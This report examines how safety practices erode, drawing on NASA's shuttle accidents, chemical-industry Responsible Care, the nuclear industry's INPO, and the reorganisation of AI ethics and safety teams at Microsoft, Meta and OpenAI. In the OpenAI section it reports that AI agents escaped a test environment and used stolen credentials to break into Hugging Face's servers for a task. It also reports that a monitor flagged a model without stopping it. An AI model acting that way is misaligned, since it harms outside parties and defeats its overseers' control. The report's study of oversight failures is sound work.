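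The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described the first mechanism of decay, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in her 1996 book on Challenger. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, so the first damaged ring meant that the joint was not working as designed. Engineers studied the damage, judged it tolerable and cleared the next flight. When more rings came back damaged, they came to expect damage, and every safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. They then accepted slightly worse damage by the same reasoning.

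NASA treated the foam in much the same way, coming to regard the damage it caused as a maintenance problem to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the strike a lower classification than earlier ones of the same kind. They postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after the next flight, and then until after Columbia's.

A long run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put the shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99%. NASA flew 87 safe missions between the two accidents. If every flight had carried a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would still have been about 42% (0.99⁸⁷), so the record could not show whether the risk was much lower than 1%. An AI developer that has released 20 models without a catastrophe has even less evidence,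 particularly if each model is more capable than the last.

### Pressure for output and the poor reward for prevention

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a second mechanism in 1997. Managers keep pushing for lower costs, and staff keep looking for ways to reduce their workload. Both can see the savings, but the limit of safe operation is hard to locate until somebody crosses it. Work therefore moves towards that limit in small steps, each of which looks reasonable. Woods, in *How to Design a Safety Organization*, notes that the investigations of Columbia and of several failed Mars missions reached similar conclusions. Managers were under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper", NASA's slogan in the 1990s, and had poor feedback about shrinking safety margins, so they took greater risks without intending to.

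This pressure also put the burden of proof on engineers who raised concerns. After Columbia's launch, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, but managers wanted them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which was hard to do without the images. Unlike in 1986, safety representatives attended the meetings, but they only listened and agreed. They lacked the resources to do their own analysis, so they had little basis for challenging the programme's engineers.

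People who might have defended the safeguards had little to gain from doing so. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) examined why most efforts to introduce TQM and similar methods achieve little. They concluded that the result depends on how the effort interacts with the organisation around it, and little on the choice of technique. Skipping maintenance raises a factory's output at once, while breakdowns increase only later, and nobody can point to the breakdowns that maintenance prevented. Managers therefore tend to reward people who handle emergencies over those who prevent them. At NASA, the savings from cutting inspections appeared in the same year's budget, while careers in safety lost prestige.

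In 2005, the management scholar Moshe Farjoun called NASA's long decline "safety drift" and argued that NASA had missed a good opportunity to reverse it in 1999. After several close calls that year, NASA asked an independent team to examine the shuttle. The team warned that the programme was using past success to justify greater risks, and that the desire to cut costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage them.

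NASA responded to the warning in 2000 by stopping the staff cuts early and announcing that it would hire several hundred people for its human spaceflight centres. The hiring replaced some of the staff it had lost. NASA also proposed a series of safety upgrades that year, but then rejected or postponed nearly all of them. The safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money, so they were not independent of it.

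### Drug companies after serious errors

NASA is a single organisation, and its two shuttle accidents were 17 years apart. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, used NASA's history to develop a theory and then tested it on drug companies. They argued that a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. In their account, the push towards safety weakens with time, the other aims return, and they lead to the next error.

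*After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the test covered 146 companies between 1997 and 2004. After a serious error with a drug, companies ran larger clinical trials and published more articles on the results. This response faded over time, as the theory predicted.

Larger trials and more articles are evidence of a company's effort, but not that its drugs are safer. Regulators may also demand larger trials after an error, so part of the fading could reflect the regulators' attention rather than the company's. Eight years is also a short time to watch a company learn, forget and learn again. *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), a press release from the University of Texas at Austin, where two of the researchers were based, extends the finding to organizations "across all industries", which is a broad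 conclusion to draw from NASA and one industry.

Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists staff turnover, reorganisation, leadership changes and complacency after a long period without incidents as reasons organisations forget. NASA had all of these in the 1990s, so its history can't show which mattered most.

### Hindsight and organisations that avoided disaster

Drift is easy to see after it has led to an accident. The investigators knew that the foam had mattered, whereas NASA's engineers had seen it as one of many anomalies on an experimental vehicle. NASA did act on dangers that seemed more serious, and it stopped launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and other problems.

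Several reviews at the time were reassuring. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration found that the early cuts had come mainly from greater efficiency. NASA's outside safety panel concluded in 1996 that streamlining the shuttle programme had not created unacceptable risks. Even after the Columbia accident, the investigation board could not say straightforwardly whether budget limits had threatened safety.

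Some warnings came before the Columbia accident, so hindsight does not explain everything. A White House committee warned in 1990 that NASA would probably lose another shuttle within several years. In 1995 a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center wrote to President Clinton that removing cross-checks between two engineering teams would endanger the crew. Neither the committee nor the engineer identified the foam, but both recognised that the margin of safety was thin or shrinking.

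The board's support for Vaughan's theory is also less independent than it looks. Vaughan explains in *NASA Revisited* that the board hired her as a consultant and staff researcher, and that she wrote a chapter of its report.

A shortage of money cannot be a sufficient explanation for NASA's accidents, because many organisations work under similar pressure without a disaster. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, compared NASA with American air traffic control, which she had studied at four sites in and around Boston. Both were government agencies with tight schedules and too little money, and air traffic control was also short of staff, but only NASA had repeated catastrophes.

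One difference she points to is that airliners are standardised, while the shuttle was an experimental vehicle. Air traffic controllers may therefore find it easier to spot anything abnormal. The contrast became less clear after she published it, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

The board also compared NASA with the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes, the people who set technical requirements and grant waivers do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The director of the reactor programme serves for at least eight years. The reactor programme had also taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the Challenger accident since 1996, while NASA did not use its own accidents to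 train new engineers or future managers.

The Aerospace Corporation, an independent non-profit under no pressure over cost or schedule, checked the Air Force's rocket launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones.

These comparisons suggest that independent checks can survive pressure for output, but the board chose organisations with good safety records and did not look for ones that had independent checks and failed anyway. The Air Force and commercial companies may also have used different rockets or launched different payloads, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

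### What NASA changed after Columbia

The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which it wanted NASA to carry out before the next flight, as Warwick reported at the time. It called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. This authority would be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also repeated the Rogers Commission's demand that the safety office have direct authority over safety staff.

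NASA created an independent engineering body, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, in 2003, and it was still operating 20 years later. NASA also made its mission management meetings more structured. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 urgent recommendations before the shuttle flew again in July 2005. A large piece of foam came off the tank on that flight too, and NASA paused flights again to redesign that part of the tank.

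The engineering centre has survived, but that doesn't show how often programme managers have had to change a decision because of it, which would be better evidence that the reform has held. The shuttle's later record doesn't settle the question either. NASA flew it 22 more times without losing a crew before retiring it in 2011. But two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights in a row.

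## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

In private industry, one company's disaster can hurt its competitors, which gives them a reason to act together. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded in 1985 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental commitments, and American companies adopted it in 1989.

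Both programmes are forms of industry self-regulation, in which companies agree to common rules that go beyond the law. A nuclear operator that ignored INPO risked higher insurance premiums and trouble with the federal regulator, but for more than ten years an American chemical company could neglect Responsible Care with hardly any consequences.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, observed that trade associations imposed them only in industries that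 the public and the government saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

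Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. The association relied instead on embarrassment, and held meetings where executives of leading companies could put pressure on the laggards.

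### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required these facilities to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's total with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier than comparable companies. In the main comparison, members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for the fixed characteristics of each company or facility. That stricter test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were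 therefore cautious about concluding that membership slowed the reductions, but more confident that it had not sped them up.

After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about two among members. This may be because Responsible Care drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and left them with less to cut.

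The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully report large reductions since joining, even if the programme had contributed nothing to them.

Another problem with King and Lenox's main comparison is that companies chose whether to join. Some may have joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution and hoped to learn from others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant whose pollution they were measuring. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical joining because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, whatever its own record, so a later change in its pollution is more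 likely to be due to the programme.

The published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the average member's plant was three to four years behind those comparable plants.

The exact figure depends on the method. The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, mostly found no difference in pollution relative to plant size, and found increases of 7 to 9% in only some tests. The method also assumes that pressure on one plant does not change pollution at another. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, Responsible Care would look more harmful than it was. But neither version found that members, on average, reduced pollution more than comparable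 companies.

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. A company suffers much of the damage when its plant explodes, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. Members may have followed the programme's advice where it saved them money and neglected it elsewhere.

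### The move to outside certification

By October 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had replaced the old codes with a single management system and required outside verification of members' security measures, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 Responsible Care began requiring all participants to be certified by independent third parties, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Research may have helped bring this about. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report according to which his work with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

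Certification made it harder for a company to claim that it followed practices it had never introduced. But auditors certified management systems, and a company with an orderly system can still emit a lot of pollution. The pollution data in the two main studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they can't show whether members became cleaner after certification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limited their warning to programmes that resemble Responsible Care before 2002 and lack outside certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) noted that some researchers considered voluntary pollution programmes in general quite effective, while others thought they did nothing or made pollution worse.

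### How INPO puts pressure on nuclear operators

INPO began with a similar problem, since an accident at any reactor could turn the public against all of them. But it had inspectors, and several ways to make operators listen to them. Part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which INPO wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, describes how the inspections now work:

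1. Operators send INPO performance data, and its staff look for signs of decline between inspections.
2. A team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews, with about 18 to 25 specialists, alternate with visits by smaller teams. INPO brings in employees of other operators as well as its own staff.
3. The inspectors watch control room crews deal with simulated emergencies, and examine maintenance, training and management.
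4. INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and tells the operator's chief executive the result at a meeting.
5. If performance is poor, INPO draws up a plan with the operator and may send experts from other companies to help.

Other chief executives see the ratings too. Around 2010, INPO's president gathered the heads of all 26 operators in a private room once a year and showed them every plant's rating. Any chief executive whose plant was rated 4 had to explain the rating to the others there. INPO then congratulated the plants rated 1 at a larger dinner.

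Operators also pay lower insurance premiums for better-rated plants, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can look at the ratings and takes them into account. The insurer requires operators to belong to INPO or show that they have arranged equivalent oversight. By 2010, no operator had tried to do without INPO.

Finally, INPO can tell the NRC about serious problems. In the mid-1980s its inspectors repeatedly reported poor safety at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a recovery plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988, which showed other operators that INPO could end careers.

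| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a company | The company itself | INPO staff and employees of other operators |
| Who sees the assessment | The trade association | Other chief executives and the insurer |
| What happens after a poor one | Offers of help and pressure from other members | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, possibly a report to the NRC |
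| What the public can check | Emissions that companies report by law | Very little, because the ratings are confidential |

INPO is not independent of the industry. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies, according to INPO. Its members also fund it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether this compromises INPO's judgement, and has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

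### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. American plants have kept improving since. In the 2026 report, INPO says that unplanned and extended shutdowns have become much rarer over the past decade, that safety systems are more reliable, and that far fewer plants receive its lower ratings.

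The ratings are weak evidence, because INPO both helps the plants and rates them, and outsiders cannot tell whether its standards have changed. Shutdowns and equipment failures are more objective measures, but INPO was only one of several reasons they fell. The NRC was inspecting the same plants, and operators had a financial reason to make them reliable, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gave the operators most of the credit in an interview (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). He also credited the industry's research institute, trade association and insurer.

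Researchers cannot separate these influences for INPO as they did for Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could compare Responsible Care members with hundreds of companies outside the programme, but they note that in more concentrated industries almost every company tends to join at the same time. No comparable group of American operators was outside INPO, so nobody can say how safe American reactors would have become without it.

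INPO's regular inspections also missed some problems. INPO began a separate programme of visits in 2003, after leaks had corroded parts of the reactor cooling system at several plants.

INPO's success is therefore plausible but hard to measure. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that INPO made reactors safer.

### When companies keep their promises

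Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined how inspection affects self-regulation in many industries. They sampled American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to find their own violations and disclose them to the government, and the study looked at which of these then complied better with the law.

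Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. These results are compatible, because regular inspection gives every manager a reason to keep a promise, but someone who made it only to escape a penalty has little reason to continue once the danger has passed. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

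Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, similarly found that facilities that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, but they found no sign of this among facilities with a history of problems. This may help explain the results for Responsible Care, which had attracted companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business.

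In the same study, regulators paid less attention to facilities after those facilities had committed to police themselves. That is a reasonable reward for a facility with a clean record. But if inspection helps make companies keep their promises, reducing scrutiny after a company makes one may make the company less likely to keep it.

These findings are observational. Regulators choose which facilities to watch, so closely watched ones may differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture. Still, the findings fit the history of INPO, whose inspectors worked in an industry that the NRC was already inspecting. King and Lenox compared INPO with Responsible Care and similarly suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

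### Why AI developers might find INPO hard to copy

Rees thought INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care: it dealt with fewer companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely for customers and staff. A nuclear operator was unlikely to lose business by showing another operator's engineers how it maintained its pumps, whereas an AI developer could give away its main advantage by letting a rival's engineers examine its unreleased model. Developers have so far brought in outside organisations instead of rivals, which partly avoids this problem.

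INPO now has to deal with competing companies. Place told Gallier that developers of new reactors want to protect their designs, and that INPO was preparing non-disclosure agreements so it could talk to some of them. It had little contact with others, many of which were developing very small reactors. If these companies join and share their mistakes, that will be better evidence about how AI companies might behave than the older operators' record.

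Shared reputation may also be a weaker incentive in AI. An accident at one developer could lead governments to restrict all of them, as nuclear operators feared after Three Mile Island. But customers can switch between AI models quite easily, so a competitor might gain from the accident before governments imposed any restrictions. In this respect AI developers resemble chemical companies more than nuclear operators. Chemical companies also competed with each other, and their shared bad reputation was not enough to make them reduce pollution faster.

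### Why both programmes lasted

Responsible Care lasted through a decade in which its American members did no better on pollution than other companies. By about 2010, companies in 53 countries were taking part. An American company that left had to give up its membership of the trade association and any say in its lobbying, while staying in cost little if the company did only the paperwork. This supports Meyer and Rowan's view that a formal programme can survive without changing what people do. But the association did change the programme, adding outside checks after researchers and some of the industry's own leaders had called the results disappointing.

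INPO became harder to remove because other organisations relied on it. Operators have to meet the insurer's requirement, and they also need accredited training programmes. The NRC accepts accreditation through INPO as a way of meeting a federal rule on training. An operator that wanted to leave INPO would have to find substitutes for the insurance and the accreditation.

The chemical and nuclear programmes both lasted long enough for researchers to study them, so they are weak evidence of how often self-regulation survives. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, began a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The commission's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it fundamentally flawed.

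INPO's long success could also lead it to do less. In 2021 it replaced some of its inspections with visits by a basic team of four, and it now expects the best plants to rely more on themselves. It adds inspectors where performance is worse and has more data between visits than it used to, so the change may simply put effort where the risk is greatest. In January 2026 Place said that just under 70% of plants were in the category that gets the least attention, and that INPO wanted 90% there by 2030. NASA also cut its checks after a run of safe flights, although mainly to save money and without INPO's continuous monitoring. INPO's ratings are confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice if its inspections became too light.

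## Ethics and safety teams inside AI companies

Nuclear operators that neglect safety have to answer to outside inspectors. AI companies have relied much more on internal teams, and since 2022 they have closed, split or merged many of them.

The earliest teams worked on what companies called responsible AI or AI ethics. They checked, for example, whether a product treated some groups worse than others. The safety teams that frontier developers set up later mostly study misuse of powerful models and loss of control over them. Both kinds of team have to persuade colleagues to spend time on work that may delay a launch.

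### Responsible AI teams from 2018 to 2023

Technology companies built up their ethics teams during the "techlash", a wave of public anger at the industry around 2018. Google published principles for AI that year, and Microsoft opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies hired social scientists and engineers for this work and released tools for checking whether a model was fair. Critics soon accused the companies of "ethics washing", or exaggerating their concern to protect their reputations.

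The cuts began in 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and laid off about half of its staff within days, including all but one member of its machine learning ethics team. The team's research had sometimes embarrassed the company. In 2021 Twitter's researchers reported that its ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied.

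Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023. A vice-president had told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

The Office of Responsible AI, which writes Microsoft's rules for responsible AI, stayed open. The ethics and society team had helped designers apply those rules to particular products. It had also warned that a new image generator could hurt artists by copying their styles. According to Platformer, Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without adopting the team's proposed safeguards. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the warning.

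Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, moved most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products, and said it would keep investing in responsible AI work.

Only Twitter's cut was clearly an abandonment, and it followed a change of owner. Whether Meta's change was also an abandonment depends on what the team's members did in their new group. Microsoft closed the team that gave advice but kept the office whose rules other departments had to follow. This fits Perkmann and Spicer's account of entrenchment, in which a practice is harder to drop once other work depends on it. However, the office may have survived just because it had better connections to senior management.

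The number of people working on responsible AI at Microsoft grew after the closure, by the company's own count. In May 2023 it reported nearly 350, just over a third of them full time. A year later it reported more than 400, over half of them full time, so full-time staff had risen from roughly 120 to more than 200. In early 2024, Google broke up a team that checked its products against its AI principles, after the team's founder left. It moved most of the members into a larger trust and safety department. Companies rarely publish such figures, and outsiders know little about how most of these teams have fared since.

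### Persuasion without authority

Ali and colleagues studied the daily work of ethics staff. They spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and interviewed 25 of the more than 150 people they contacted. Most of the 25 worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many people declined to be interviewed because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the worst experiences may be missing. The most contented staff may also be missing if they saw no reason to talk.

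The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly. One, who had held ethics roles at several companies, said everyone she approached was happy to help. But senior managers had given the ethics staff little authority or money, so the staff had to persuade product teams one at a time.

Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles. First, the companies prioritised product launches, so a proposal that might delay one was unlikely to succeed. Second, the companies rewarded measurable results, and ethics staff could rarely measure the harm they had prevented. Repenning and Sterman found the same problem with factory maintenance. Third, constant reorganisation disrupted working relationships. An ethics specialist might spend months earning a product manager's trust before one of them moved to another team. Software companies reorganise routinely, which can damage ethics work even when nobody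 intends it.

People who raised concerns therefore took a personal risk, and the risk was greatest for staff from marginalised backgrounds. Ali and colleagues call the result decoupling, and think AI ethics is especially prone to a form of it in which staff follow the policy but the policy has little effect. For example, a team might carefully document every model without anyone changing a model because of the documents.

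*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines which parts of AI ethics work had become routine at technology companies, based on interviews with 26 people in the United States who did this work or had done so in the previous three years. The parts that had become routine were mostly steps in the product release process, standard documentation, and technical tools that other teams could reuse. Earlier research cited in the paper found ethics staff adding their own questions to the privacy review that products already had to go through, so they did not have to argue for a new one.

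Staff still had trouble changing the products themselves because they did not control the product or its timetable, depended on support from senior managers, and struggled to make a speculative harm sound urgent. They had more success when they argued that a law might soon require the change or that it would make the product better. Concerns that fitted neither argument tended to be dropped, which is why Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics".

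American personnel specialists had used much the same arguments about lawsuits and efficiency to keep equal opportunity programmes going. Some practices became routine and others did not, as in the Indian textile plants, which kept recording defects after many had stopped meeting to discuss them. Both interview studies rely on what staff said about their own work, and neither followed a team over time, so they are better evidence of why these teams were weak than of which ones survived.

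### Four teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has publicly created and reorganised more safety teams than any other frontier developer. Outsiders could follow four of them by name.

| Team | Task | Leaders | Lifespan | Where its work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control future AI systems that are smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research teams |
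| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for much more capable AI | Miles Brundage | Ended October 2024; no announced start | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's stated mission among its staff and the public | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Assess whether models pose catastrophic risks and design safeguards | Aleksander Madry, then others | From October 2023; OpenAI disputes a report that it ended in July 2026 | Specialists in separate subjects |

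OpenAI gave Superalignment the most ambitious task, which was to solve the main technical problems within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the board's attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024). He and Leike left in May 2024. Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research.

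The next team also closed when its leader left. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. He said that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Obsolete's *End of an Era* describes Brundage as one of the last of OpenAI's early safety staff. The economists on his team moved to the new chief economist's team, and he arranged for some other projects to go to Achiam's new team.

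That team, Mission Alignment, did more to explain OpenAI's purpose than to test its models, so its closure is weaker evidence about technical safety work. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation. The team lasted 16 months, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), a blog post critical of the company. Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist and left in July 2026, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's departures. A project that began under Brundage could therefore have belonged to three teams in less than a year and a half, the kind of disruption Ali's interviewees complained about.

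The Preparedness team was more directly involved in releasing models. It ran the tests required by OpenAI's safety framework, also called Preparedness. OpenAI moved Madry, the team's first head, to other research in July 2024, and in December 2025 Altman publicly advertised for a new head. The team kept working through these changes, perhaps because OpenAI needed its results for each major launch, whereas no launch depended on Superalignment's research.

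### The dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years in the post, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new position of vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

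That month OpenAI also disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work, on subjects such as biological risk and cyberattacks, to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI presented the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

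OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the denial.

In both accounts, separate people are in charge of separate risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, and an organisation chart might not settle that. Preparedness has survived with a different structure if the specialists plan their tests together and one of them writes a joint assessment, but if each answers mainly to the demands of a different product group, only the team's name remains.

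### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers disagreed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was part of his job.

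OpenAI has not published details of the alleged breach, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The three researchers also warned that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking freely. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because remaining staff don't know what counts as a breach either.

David Robinson resigned in the same week. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his 3 October essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care, and that AI developers should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's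 mistake from causing a disaster.

According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, Robinson gave the example of a training run after the Hugging Face incident. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and a person ended the run two and a half hours later. Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

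OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and satisfied employees seldom write essays about their jobs. But Robinson's criticism is harder to dismiss than most because he did not accuse OpenAI of scrapping its safety work. He praised his former colleagues, and the reports he oversaw had kept appearing through successive launches, but he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). If he is right, the danger is that OpenAI's safety work will decay while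 the teams doing it stay open, so counting closed teams would not reveal the problem.

### Abandonment or integration

OpenAI explains several of these changes by saying that safety work belongs inside research and product development. There is a good case for this. A separate team that tests a finished model can find a problem, but the people who train the model are better placed to prevent it. Keeping an agent inside its test environment also requires engineers who run that environment every day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards at each stage of a model's life: sandboxes (closed-off test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release. A small team outside the research organisation would struggle to run all of these safeguards.

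NASA's managers made a similar argument in the 1990s before they cut inspections. Integration can make engineers more responsible for safety while removing the colleagues who had no stake in the launch date. The US Navy's reactor programme avoids this by keeping its technical authority independent.

Neither abandonment nor integration explains what happened to all four teams. Superalignment looks most like abandonment, at least of the large, long-term programme that OpenAI had promised. Preparedness looks more like integration, because the testing continued. Too little is public about what happened to the projects of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment to judge either case. It would be easier to tell the two explanations apart with evidence about staff, budget, the power to delay a release, and whether one person is responsible for the work as a whole.

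Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that departures had cut this to about 16. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks. The figures are one former employee's estimate and depend on whom he counted. OpenAI has since hired many more people, so a count today would need to be given as a share of all staff. It would also need to include only those who still spend most of their time on safety, since people can keep their jobs in a reorganisation and be working on something else six months later.

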